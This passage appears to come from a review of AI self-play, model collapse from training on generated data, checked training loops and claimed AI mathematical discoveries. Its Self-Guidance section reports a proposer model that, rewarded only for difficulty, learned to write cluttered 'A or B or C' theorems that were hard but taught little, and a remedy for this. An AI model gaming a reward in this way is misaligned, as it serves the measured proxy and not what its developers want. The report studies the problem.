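*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes the answers from human-written text. One model acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents, writes a question and extracts the answer from the passage. It then has to answer the question as solver, without seeing the passage. The proposer can therefore write questions about things the solver has never learned, whereas in R-Zero the proposer and solver have much the same knowledge.

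If V is the variance of the solver's results, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the proposer's reward is

exp(−(V − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The variance V is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right, which gives a reward of 1. With one correct answer in eight, V is about 0.11 and the reward falls to 0.37. SPICE therefore favours problems of medium difficulty, whereas Absolute Zero gives its highest reward when only one answer is right. In SPICE, a badly formatted question gets a reward of −0.1.

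Over 640 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on a mix of mathematics and general reasoning tests rose from 35.8% to 44.9%, and Qwen3-8B-Base's rose from 43.0% to 48.7%. Two OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama, gained 10.5 and 11.9 points, so the effect is not limited to Qwen models.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the proposer and solver had both improved. The success rate of a solver saved at step 200 fell from 55% to 35% on problems from later proposers. Later solvers raised the success rate on problems from a proposer saved at the same step from 55% to 85%. This is good evidence that the problems became harder and the solver became better at answering them. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the problems, since a wrongly extracted answer also lowers the success rate.

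SPICE's documents keep supplying new material, so the loop is not closed. They also limit what SPICE can verify, because the proposer can misread a passage and the passage itself can be wrong. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes another way to bring in human material, by showing R-Zero's proposer a few human-written examples and mixing human problems into the solver's training.

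### Problems that are hard but teach little

All these rewards use difficulty as a substitute for what developers want, which is information the solver can learn from one problem and use on others. Zhao and colleagues define their ideal reward as the improvement expected from training on a task. Measuring that improvement directly would require training and testing a model for each task, as SEAL does for its self-edits. Counting successful attempts takes far less compute, but a task can be hard without containing anything to learn, as Rule 30 was in the cellular automaton experiments.

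Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that long training pushes a proposer towards such problems. They gave a fixed set of 3,323 theorems to DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs. For each theorem still unproved, a proposer wrote a simpler, related one. The solver attempted both, and Lean checked the proofs.

When the reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer eventually began writing needlessly complicated theorems. More than 80% of them had conclusions made up of alternatives ("A or B or C"), against fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Proving one alternative is enough to prove such a theorem, so much of the difficulty presumably came from sorting through the clutter. The solver had more solvable problems to practise on than before,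 but it proved fewer of the original theorems than it did with the researchers' remedy.

The remedy adds a third role, the Guide, filled by a frozen copy of the original model. The Guide scores each new theorem on how closely it relates to its target and how cleanly it is stated. The system multiplies this score by the reward for difficulty, so a messy theorem gets little reward even if it is suitably hard. With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about as short and simple as the original ones over 200 rounds.

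A curve fitted to the results predicts that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The fitted values are uncertain by about 1.1%, so the Guide's contribution looks small. Having the proposer write problems for particular unproved theorems seems to have mattered more. When the proposer had neither target theorems nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. A fixed, untrained proposer, as in AlphaProof, did help, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote.

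After 6.3 million attempts, the 7B model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each. The comparison favors the smaller model, which made about 1,900 attempts for each original theorem (counting some at generated theorems) and was credited with solving a theorem if it had proved it even once. Self-play also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, which is a better sign of progress. All these theorems were in the training set, however, so the result doesn't show that the model became better at mathematics in general.

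The proposer also needs a solver whose results vary across attempts at the same problem. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a widely used kind of algorithm, its attempts at a problem became nearly identical. It then solved most problems either every time or never, and the proposer gets no reward in either case. This sharpening can therefore halt self-play by removing the problems of intermediate difficulty it depends on. Bailey and colleagues avoided this with their own method, which reinforced correct proofs only for problems that the solver proved at most half the time.

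### Repetition disguised as variety

A proposer can also write the same problem repeatedly in different words, such as by turning a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that R-Zero's penalty misses this because it compares only wording, and only within one batch. As training went on, the penalty fell but repetition increased. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed 71% of new questions as repeats of earlier ones at first and 84% later.

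Li, Huang and colleagues found the same problem in a sample from R-Zero's fifth round, where three types of question made up 59.5% of the total. Comparing the questions by wording had split the largest type into 22 groups. The penalty on a question is proportional to the size of its group, so splitting a type into 22 equal groups reduces each question's penalty to 1/22 of what it should be.

R-Diverse has a separate model translate each question into a short program that solves it, then compares the programs. It also keeps a record of earlier rounds and penalises questions that resemble anything in it. The share of new questions that repeated old ones fell only from 59% to 53%, but the 4B model's mathematics score rose in every round, from 42.58% to 52.59% after five. An 8B model's score rose from 49.18% to 56.46%.

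The size of the gain is less certain than these figures suggest. When Li, Huang and colleagues ran R-Diverse on the same 4B model, the model's best score within five rounds was 3.65 points above its starting score, compared with 10.01 in the original paper. The two papers' scores for the untrained model (42.58% and 46.17%) differ by 3.59 points, nearly as much as the 3.65-point gain, presumably because they ran the tests differently.

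Their own method, R-Quest, deals with both repetition and ill-posed questions. Before self-play begins, they train the solver to reject ill-posed questions, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. During self-play, a frozen copy of the base model compares each new question with eight others and rejects it if any is of the same type. The 4B model reached its best score, 51.92%, in the tenth round. Removing the validity check made performance collapse in the later rounds, while removing the novelty check caused a gentler decline, with performance still above the base model's.

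R-Quest kept its gains but improved slowly after the first round. It passed R-Zero's best score of 49.10% in that round, and the other nine rounds together added less than three points. In round ten, its majority answers to well-posed questions were right 54.69% of the time, far above R-Zero's 2.06%, but many labels were still wrong. With 16 comparisons per question instead of eight, the questions were even less repetitive but the mathematics scores were lower, perhaps because the stricter rule also removed harder versions of familiar problems.

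### How long the gains lasted

| Method | Parameters | How long performance improved | Outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 3 to 14 billion | The 3B model levelled off at about 200 steps; the 7B and 14B models continued to improve | Python |
| R-Zero | 4 billion | 3 rounds, then a fall below the starting score by round 10 | None for the answers |
| SPICE | 3 to 8 billion | Higher scores after 640 steps, the full run | 20,000 documents |
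| R-Diverse | 4 and 8 billion | 5 rounds, the full run | Separate models that write and compare programs |
| R-Quest | 4 billion | 10 rounds, with small fluctuations | Labels from GPT-5.6-Sol before self-play |
| Self-Guidance | 7 billion | 200 rounds | Lean and 3,323 existing theorems |

These lengths are hard to compare because rounds differ greatly in size. In R-Diverse, one round has 5 training steps for the proposer and 15 for the solver, so the full run has only 100 steps. In the Self-Guidance experiment, one round includes more than 26,000 attempts at the original theorems alone.

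Other recent results are mixed. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model for images and text was still improving in its fifth round. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions with a search engine, models improved substantially in the first round, but results after the second depended on model size. Among the methods in the table, the one that kept improving longest used a proof checker and a fixed set of outside problems, while R-Zero, which had neither, declined soonest. This fits the idea that outside checks or problems keep self-play improving a model, but no experiment has compared all these methods under the same conditions.

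### Self-written tasks and new facts

Even reliable checks don't guarantee that self-play can teach a model new facts. To test this, *SE-BENCH* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives meaningless names to 268 functions from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. For example, `numpy.mean`, which computes an average, becomes `zwc.kocito`. A model may study the documentation during training but must then solve simple programming problems without it. Because a model couldn't guess the names, a correct solution shows that it has learned them.

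After Absolute Zero training, Qwen3-8B solved none of the problems. Yuan and colleagues then had the same model write tasks and tests with access to the documentation, and fine-tuned it with supervised learning on its own solutions, with the documentation removed from the training text. The model then solved 22.5% of the problems that needed one function and 8.7% of those that needed several. The same training on carefully prepared tasks gave 39.6% and 11.6%. The model could therefore write useful exercises for itself, although all the facts in them came from the documentation.

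When the documentation stayed in the training text, the model again solved none of the test problems, apparently because it had learned to look the names up instead of remembering them. Reinforcement learning failed for other reasons. Yuan and colleagues found that adding either of two standard features to a version that worked reduced its score to zero. One feature clips updates. If clipping limited each increase in probability to 20%, a name that started at one in a million would need at least 76 updates to become nearly certain. The other feature makes below-average answers less likely, which may erase a new name before the model has properly learned it.

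Reinforcement learning did help once supervised training had taught the model the function names. With both stages and the carefully prepared tasks, the model solved 54.4% of the one-function problems, compared with 39.6% after supervised training alone. A sample of its remaining errors suggests that it made better use of the functions it knew, often by replacing a doubtful call with ordinary Python code. It was still about as likely as before to invent function names.

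## What repeated training on unfiltered output does to a model

R-Zero tried to filter out wrong answers but still trained its solver on many of them. If developers instead train each model on the previous one's unfiltered output, the usual result is model collapse, in which successive models lose variety and accuracy. This happens because training sets are finite, and later models cannot recover what one set happens to leave out. With unlimited samples, the training steps would cancel out on average.

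### A worked example

Suppose the "model" is just a normal distribution, the bell curve that a mean and a variance define. The loop runs as follows:

1. Draw 100 samples from the true distribution and fit a normal distribution to them.
2. Draw 100 new samples from the fitted distribution.
3. Fit a normal distribution to the new samples alone, and repeat.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. It tends to be slightly too small, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With n samples, its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the true variance, so with 100 samples per round, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A few runs with unusually high variance pull this average up, so a typical run keeps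 only about 13%.

Rare cases disappear first. When the variance has fallen to 37% of the original, the standard deviation is about 60% of the original. If the mean is unchanged, values three or more original standard deviations away from it go from about one in 370 draws to about one in 1.4 million. The share of values within one original standard deviation rises from 68% to 90%, so someone who looked at a handful of samples might notice nothing wrong.

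The same thing happens to facts in text. Suppose a model states a fact in one sentence out of 10,000, and the next model is trained on 10,000 sentences from the first. There is about a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If the fact survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. After ten rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%. A larger training set would preserve this fact, but facts that appear only about once in the larger set would be at risk.

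### The founding experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known with their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, when its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They also prove that correcting the variance estimate (by dividing by 99 instead of 100) does not prevent collapse in the loop above. The variance in any single run still approaches zero with probability 1. The expected variance stays constant only because the variance becomes enormous in a few runs.

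Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the articles, then gave it each block of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64. The outputs formed a training set of the same size for the next generation. They repeated the process and printed samples up to generation 9. Later generations saw none of the original data in one setting, while in the other each generation also trained on a random 10% of it.

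The measure of performance was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 28 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. Models trained without original data lost some performance. The reported change, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. With 10% of the original data, the drop in performance was minor.

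The samples are more striking than the scores. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a muddled account of revival architecture. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Overall, later generations produced more text to which the first model would assign high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

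Some of this may be due to how the models generated the text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and therefore leaves out unlikely ones. They tested another explanation, that the models were simply repeating themselves, but penalising repetition made matters worse, doubling the perplexity.

### Keeping the original data

Few developers would throw away their human text after training one model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters in repeated rounds, starting with TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. The error on test stories rose from round to round when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when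 the output was added to the existing data.

Adding data also makes the training set larger, so the researchers tried replacing the old data with a synthetic set that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which shows that both the original stories and the amount of text mattered.

A simple case shows why it matters whether generated data replaces the old data or is added to it. Suppose each model estimates a mean, and the average of each new batch equals the current estimate plus a random error e. If the batch replaces the old data, the next estimate includes all of e, so the errors add up, and after n rounds the expected squared error is n times what it was after the first. If the batch is added to the old data, in round i it is one of i equal batches, so it moves the estimate by only e/i and adds 1/i² times the first round's expected squared error. The total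 is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first round's error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that error.

| Training data in each round | Squared error after n rounds, relative to the first | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | n | 100 |
| Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 5.2 |
| Original data and all later batches | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.6 |

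Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the last result for linear regression, provided the original data stays in the set and each round adds the same amount. The result holds even as the original data shrinks to a small share of the total (1% after 100 rounds). *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound to other statistical models. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that maximum-likelihood training can also avoid collapse this way under standard assumptions. It also constructs artificial cases without those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

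A model can lose rare cases even when its error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. The error rose slowly even when they kept the original photographs. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask a different question: if part of a training set is synthetic, does making the whole set larger still reduce the error? For linear regression with n items, d adjustable numbers and noise of variance σ², they find

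error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic data departs from the real data. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. They call this plateau strong model collapse and say that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough to cause it.

Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and d is 100. With a synthetic share of 10%, the second term is 0.01, so increasing the training set from 10,000 items to a million reduces the total error only from 0.02 to about 0.0101. With a share of 1%, the second term is 0.0001, which adds little to the error at 10,000 items but doubles it at a million. The smaller the share, the larger the training set has to be before the error levels off.

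Giving the synthetic items less weight doesn't solve the problem. With enough real data, the best weight for them is close to zero. The researchers also mixed synthetic stories into the training data of a small GPT-2 model, and even moderate amounts slowed its improvement. They predict that the error will eventually level off.

These results are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who study whether the error keeps growing over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues study whether it keeps falling as the data grows, assuming c² stays fixed. If each new batch came from a better generator, c² would shrink and the plateau would be lower. Researchers still disagree about what share of the data must be real. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares of human data are not enough and that models need more than earlier work implied.

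### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three define it as a rise in error on real data, whether any rise, a catastrophic one or one without limit. Four concern the output: its variety falls almost to nothing, common types of item merge or disappear, rare items disappear, or invented items appear that resemble nothing in the real data. The eighth is a change in how quickly extra data reduces the error.

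Researchers can therefore look at the same graph and disagree. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that adding data prevents collapse. (Schaeffer is an author of both critical papers, so this is not a neutral review.)

Whether the loop causes collapse depends on how collapse is defined. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. After 100 rounds in the last row of the table, the training set is 100 times its original size. That much natural data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of its starting value, but the error instead rose by a factor of 1.6. The error is therefore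 bounded, but about 160 times what it would have been with natural data. Keeping the original data limits the damage, but in this calculation the model would have done better without any generated data.

Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how long total collapse would take. If a model copies the frequencies in its training set exactly, the expected number of rounds before only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the set times its entropy. With a quadrillion tokens of text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of collapse. But a fact that appears about once in the set has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, however large the set is. The researchers expect no catastrophic rise in error, but they expect models to lose rare cases and cannot say how many or how fast.

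### What a checker changes

All these calculations assume that nobody checks the generated data. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its usual answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it kept 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases. But the candidate it gave the highest probability was that accurate in only 19.2%, so the model's own probabilities did not identify its best answers.

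The researchers then trained new models on the first model's answers. One trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the amount of original data, was worse than the first model. A model trained on only the accurate answers was nearly twice as accurate as the first.

The checker does not have to be perfect. Suppose each question has two possible answers and a share p of the generated ones are wrong. A checker keeps a share φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the kept data if (1 − p)φ > pψ, that is, if

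p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that a simple classifier trained on unlimited data filtered by a checker learns the correct rule if the share of generated answers that are wrong is below a threshold, and learns the exact opposite if it is above. If the checker keeps 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the threshold is two thirds. The proof assumes that the checker judges each item independently, so it doesn't cover a mistake that the checker always accepts.

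In a test on news summaries with a less expected result, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a large collection of articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. Training on the eighth of its summaries that most resembled the human ones gave a better model than training on the entire human-written set, but this selection method needed the human summaries. A stronger model is not automatically better at selecting summaries. Llama-3 writes better summaries than Llama-2, but its selection worked about as well as a random one. Llama-2's own selection worked better, perhaps because it picked summaries that were easy to learn from.

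### Where a checked loop ends up

An imperfect checker can stop collapse but still limit what the model learns. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which the checker has a rough estimate of the truth and accepts items close to it. At first, filtering improves the model by removing random errors. Over many rounds, the model converges to the centre of the checker's estimate, which the paper calls the "knowledge center". A stricter checker changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up.

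For example, suppose the true value is 10 and the checker accepts anything from 9 to 13, a range centered on 11. A model that starts with an estimate of 8 generates values scattered around 8. The checker rejects most of the low ones, so the next estimate is higher. The estimate keeps rising, passes 10, and settles at 11, where the checker rejects as many values above the estimate as below it. The model's error has fallen from 2 to 1, though it was smaller when the estimate was passing 10. A model that started at 9.5 would also settle at 11, so its error would rise from 0.5 to 1.

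Yi and colleagues prove this for linear regression and report the same pattern in two other tests. In one, they used an image model trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of filtered training, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images, while unfiltered training ruined them. In the other, they fine-tuned a 135-million-parameter language model to write summaries. The improvement comes from information in the checker, so the loop is rather like distillation from the checker into the model.

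A checker that takes a majority vote among the model's own answers adds little new knowledge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked in round 4, levelled off, and declined from round 9. In the run by Li, Huang and colleagues, it peaked in round 3.

To look for an early warning, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model after each round on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. This difference fell to about zero in round 3, one round before the peak, while four common measures, including the variety of the wording, gave no clear signal. In theory, the difference equals the divergence between the two rounds' data plus the change in entropy, so a loss of variety can cancel out a real change in content. The measure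 may be useful for deciding when to stop, but it can't replace a checker because it doesn't test whether new content is true.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find the same pattern more widely in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey based on 1,250 papers. Researchers have demonstrated more self-improvement where the checker is stronger, while model collapse and loss of variety occur in loops with weak checks.

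### Large models and the web

The language models trained on generated text in the experiments above had at most 7 billion parameters, and the direct tests of unchecked repetition used far smaller ones, so the experiments are weak evidence about how fast the largest models would deteriorate. Chen, Wang and Qu also warn that outsiders know about work inside leading companies only from what those companies publish. Schaeffer and colleagues expect normal practice to prevent the worst outcomes, because developers keep their old data, add to it and filter it more carefully each time. Leading companies also hold large collections of human text from the web.

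In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. That is around 45 trillion tokens a year, three times the size of Llama 3's training set. But much of this text presumably stayed in private conversations, and developers filter what they collect, so the figure does not show how much of any training set is synthetic.

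Measuring that share requires recognising generated text. *SynthSentry* (2026) proposes a detector and says that earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for judging an unlabelled collection. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that developers share information about where their data came from, since otherwise only those who collected data before language models became common will have a clean supply. A company that trains a model on its own output can avoid this difficulty by labelling each item when the model writes it.

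### Rare cases and discovery

Losing a few rare cases may hardly matter for everyday uses, but it matters much more for discovery, because a new idea is unlikely to be among a model's most common outputs. Suppose a useful new approach appears in one answer out of 10,000. If the next model trains on 10,000 unchecked answers, the approach has the same 37% chance of vanishing as the fact in the earlier example. If a checker accepts every answer that uses the approach but only 5% of the others, the approach becomes about 20 times as common in one round.

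Filtering keeps a surprising truth only if the checker can recognise it as true. A checker that judges claims by how closely they match what is expected will reject such a truth as an error. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman observed a crystal with a symmetry that the textbooks of the time ruled out. A model trained on those textbooks would probably have rejected his result. A proof checker does not judge a result by how expected it is, and a well-run experiment can contradict what everyone believed.

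Keeping the original human data protects only the rare cases that people have already written down. To preserve a new idea that the model produces once, the loop has to store it and train on it in later rounds.

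## Discoveries made so far, and how independent they were

By late 2026, AI companies had claimed solutions to hundreds of open problems, most of them in mathematics. Finding a result is only part of the loop, because developers also have to store it and train on it. Four questions help to sort the cases:

- Who posed the problem?
- Who produced the answer?
- What checked it?
- Did developers train the next model on the result?

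For AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, the answer to the last question is yes, and its developers have published the details.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof learns to write formal proofs in Lean. Its central component, a network with 3 billion parameters, reads the current state of a proof (the available facts and remaining goals) and suggests tactics, short commands that each advance the proof by a step. The network also estimates how many steps remain.

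The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on some 300,000 single proof steps from Mathlib, a library of Lean proofs written by people. The loop came next:

1. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It wrote many versions of each, about 80 million statements in all.
2. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement, choosing between the two at random. It gave priority to new problems and to those it solved only some of the time.
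3. Lean checked every step.
4. The network trained on the proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof had found, with Mathlib steps making up 10% of each batch. The system discarded failed attempts.

The translations are often wrong. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a single attempt gave a correct translation for only 60% of 50 sample Olympiad problems, and for only a third of the combinatorics problems among them. This does little harm in training, because a mistranslated theorem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, unlike an ill-posed question in R-Zero, which had no right answer. In a competition, a mistranslation would mean solving the wrong problem, so experts translated the test problems by hand.

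The search builds a tree of partial proofs. In slightly simplified form, at each state s it picks the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Q is higher when fewer steps seem to remain, π is the probability that the network gives the tactic, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has already tried it, and N(s) is the total for all tactics at that state. Suppose c is 1, and the search has tried tactic A 99 times and tactic B once. If A has a Q of 0.5 and a probability of 60%, its value is 0.56. If B has a Q of 0.4 and a probability of 5%, its value is 0.65, so the search tries B next. The search therefore favors tactics with a high probability at first, but eventually tries those with a low probability too.

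The network loses one point for each tactic it uses, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the longest branch counts. With branches of three and seven tactics, the network loses seven points rather than ten, so it learns to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips), and the translation took another 100,000. A single chip would need nearly 500 years to do both.

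This training seems to have let the model solve new problems, as well as making it more reliable on those it could already solve. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps each, a level that earlier versions did not reach even with far more search. In the experiments of Yue, Chen and colleagues, by contrast, the untrained models usually caught up with the trained ones when they had enough attempts. Earlier versions of AlphaProof might also have caught up with more search than the researchers tried, but the result is better evidence that training expanded what the model could solve than a higher first-attempt score would be.

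### Practising on variants of one problem

When search alone fails, AlphaProof can run the loop again on a single problem. Guided by 791 examples, Gemini writes variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. It then writes more variants based on the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands in total. A copy of the network trains on its proofs of these variants while it keeps trying the original problem. Lean can check a proof whether or not the variant is relevant, so a poor variant wastes computing time but doesn't cause the network to train on incorrect proofs.

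The table shows the percentage of problems solved with different amounts of computation. The Putnam problems come from years that the developers kept out of the training data.

| Average budget per problem | School competitions | Past Olympiads (no geometry) | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
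| Variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the variants, because the largest budget with variants is 1,000 times that of the longest search. Going from two minutes to 12 hours of search, a factor of 360, added about 11 points on the two harder sets. If search had kept improving at that rate, it would have reached about 56% on the Olympiad problems and 53% on the Putnam problems with the full budget, not far below the scores with variants. The gains from search may well shrink before then, but Hubert and colleagues don't report a test with equal budgets.

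At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, after training for two to three days on variants of each one. One was the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini supplied hundreds of guesses, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, which was enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold, though contestants have only nine hours for all six problems.

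AlphaProof found these proofs itself, but the problems came from people who already knew the solutions. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematics also requires new ones.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has found results that were new to mathematicians, but it does so without training a model. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation program that scores any version. The system then repeats these steps:

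1. It takes some of the better programs so far from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Gemini models propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluation program runs each new version and scores it.
4. Promising versions go into the database, ready for later prompts.

Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 came from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the reduction compounds, reaching about 12% for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Anyone can confirm that the method works by multiplying out the algebra.

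Gemini's weights do not change while AlphaEvolve runs. The discoveries are stored in the database, so a model without access to it is no better than before. AlphaEvolve has also sped up software that Google uses to train Gemini, and Chen, Wang and Qu mention it as a system whose algorithms feed back into AI development. That makes the next model cheaper to train but does not put AlphaEvolve's discoveries into the model's weights.

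### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI has made much larger claims about unsolved problems. The most prominent is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal model's proof that a smooth fluid flow can break down. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and a vortex narrows and spins faster, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. This settles the two versions of the official problem that ask for a proof of breakdown, both of which allow an outside force. It does not show whether a flow can break down without one.

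OpenAI's staff chose the problem and gave the agents a good deal of direction. On 1 September 2026 they heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they set groups of agents (copies of the model that can run code and exchange messages) to work on all the open ones. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, while others looked for a breakdown. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also used a separate OpenAI tool to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

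A group of roughly 10,000 agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. In all, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, nearly 1% of the size of Llama 3's training set.

The agents built on a new result within days, but they received it in a prompt. OpenAI was still training the model while the agents worked, and switched them to a later version partway through. It does not say how it trained the model or whether the agents' work became training data.

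GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to write and verify a Lean version of the proof. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean check is therefore good evidence that the theorem is true, but much weaker evidence that the paper's argument is correct.

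How independently OpenAI reached the result is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the Euler equations with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. As Scientific American reported, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said the model had solved the Euler problem by quite different means. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to solve a version with an outside force, and says that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work. But it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, in which case some of their ideas could have reached the model through training.

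### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had already published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August. The paper says that the model generated the mathematical arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. These numbers don't give a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. It also didn't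 publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much help the model received.

Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but OpenAI says that the unchecked ones may contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing all 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that counts only errors that someone noticed quickly. An independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

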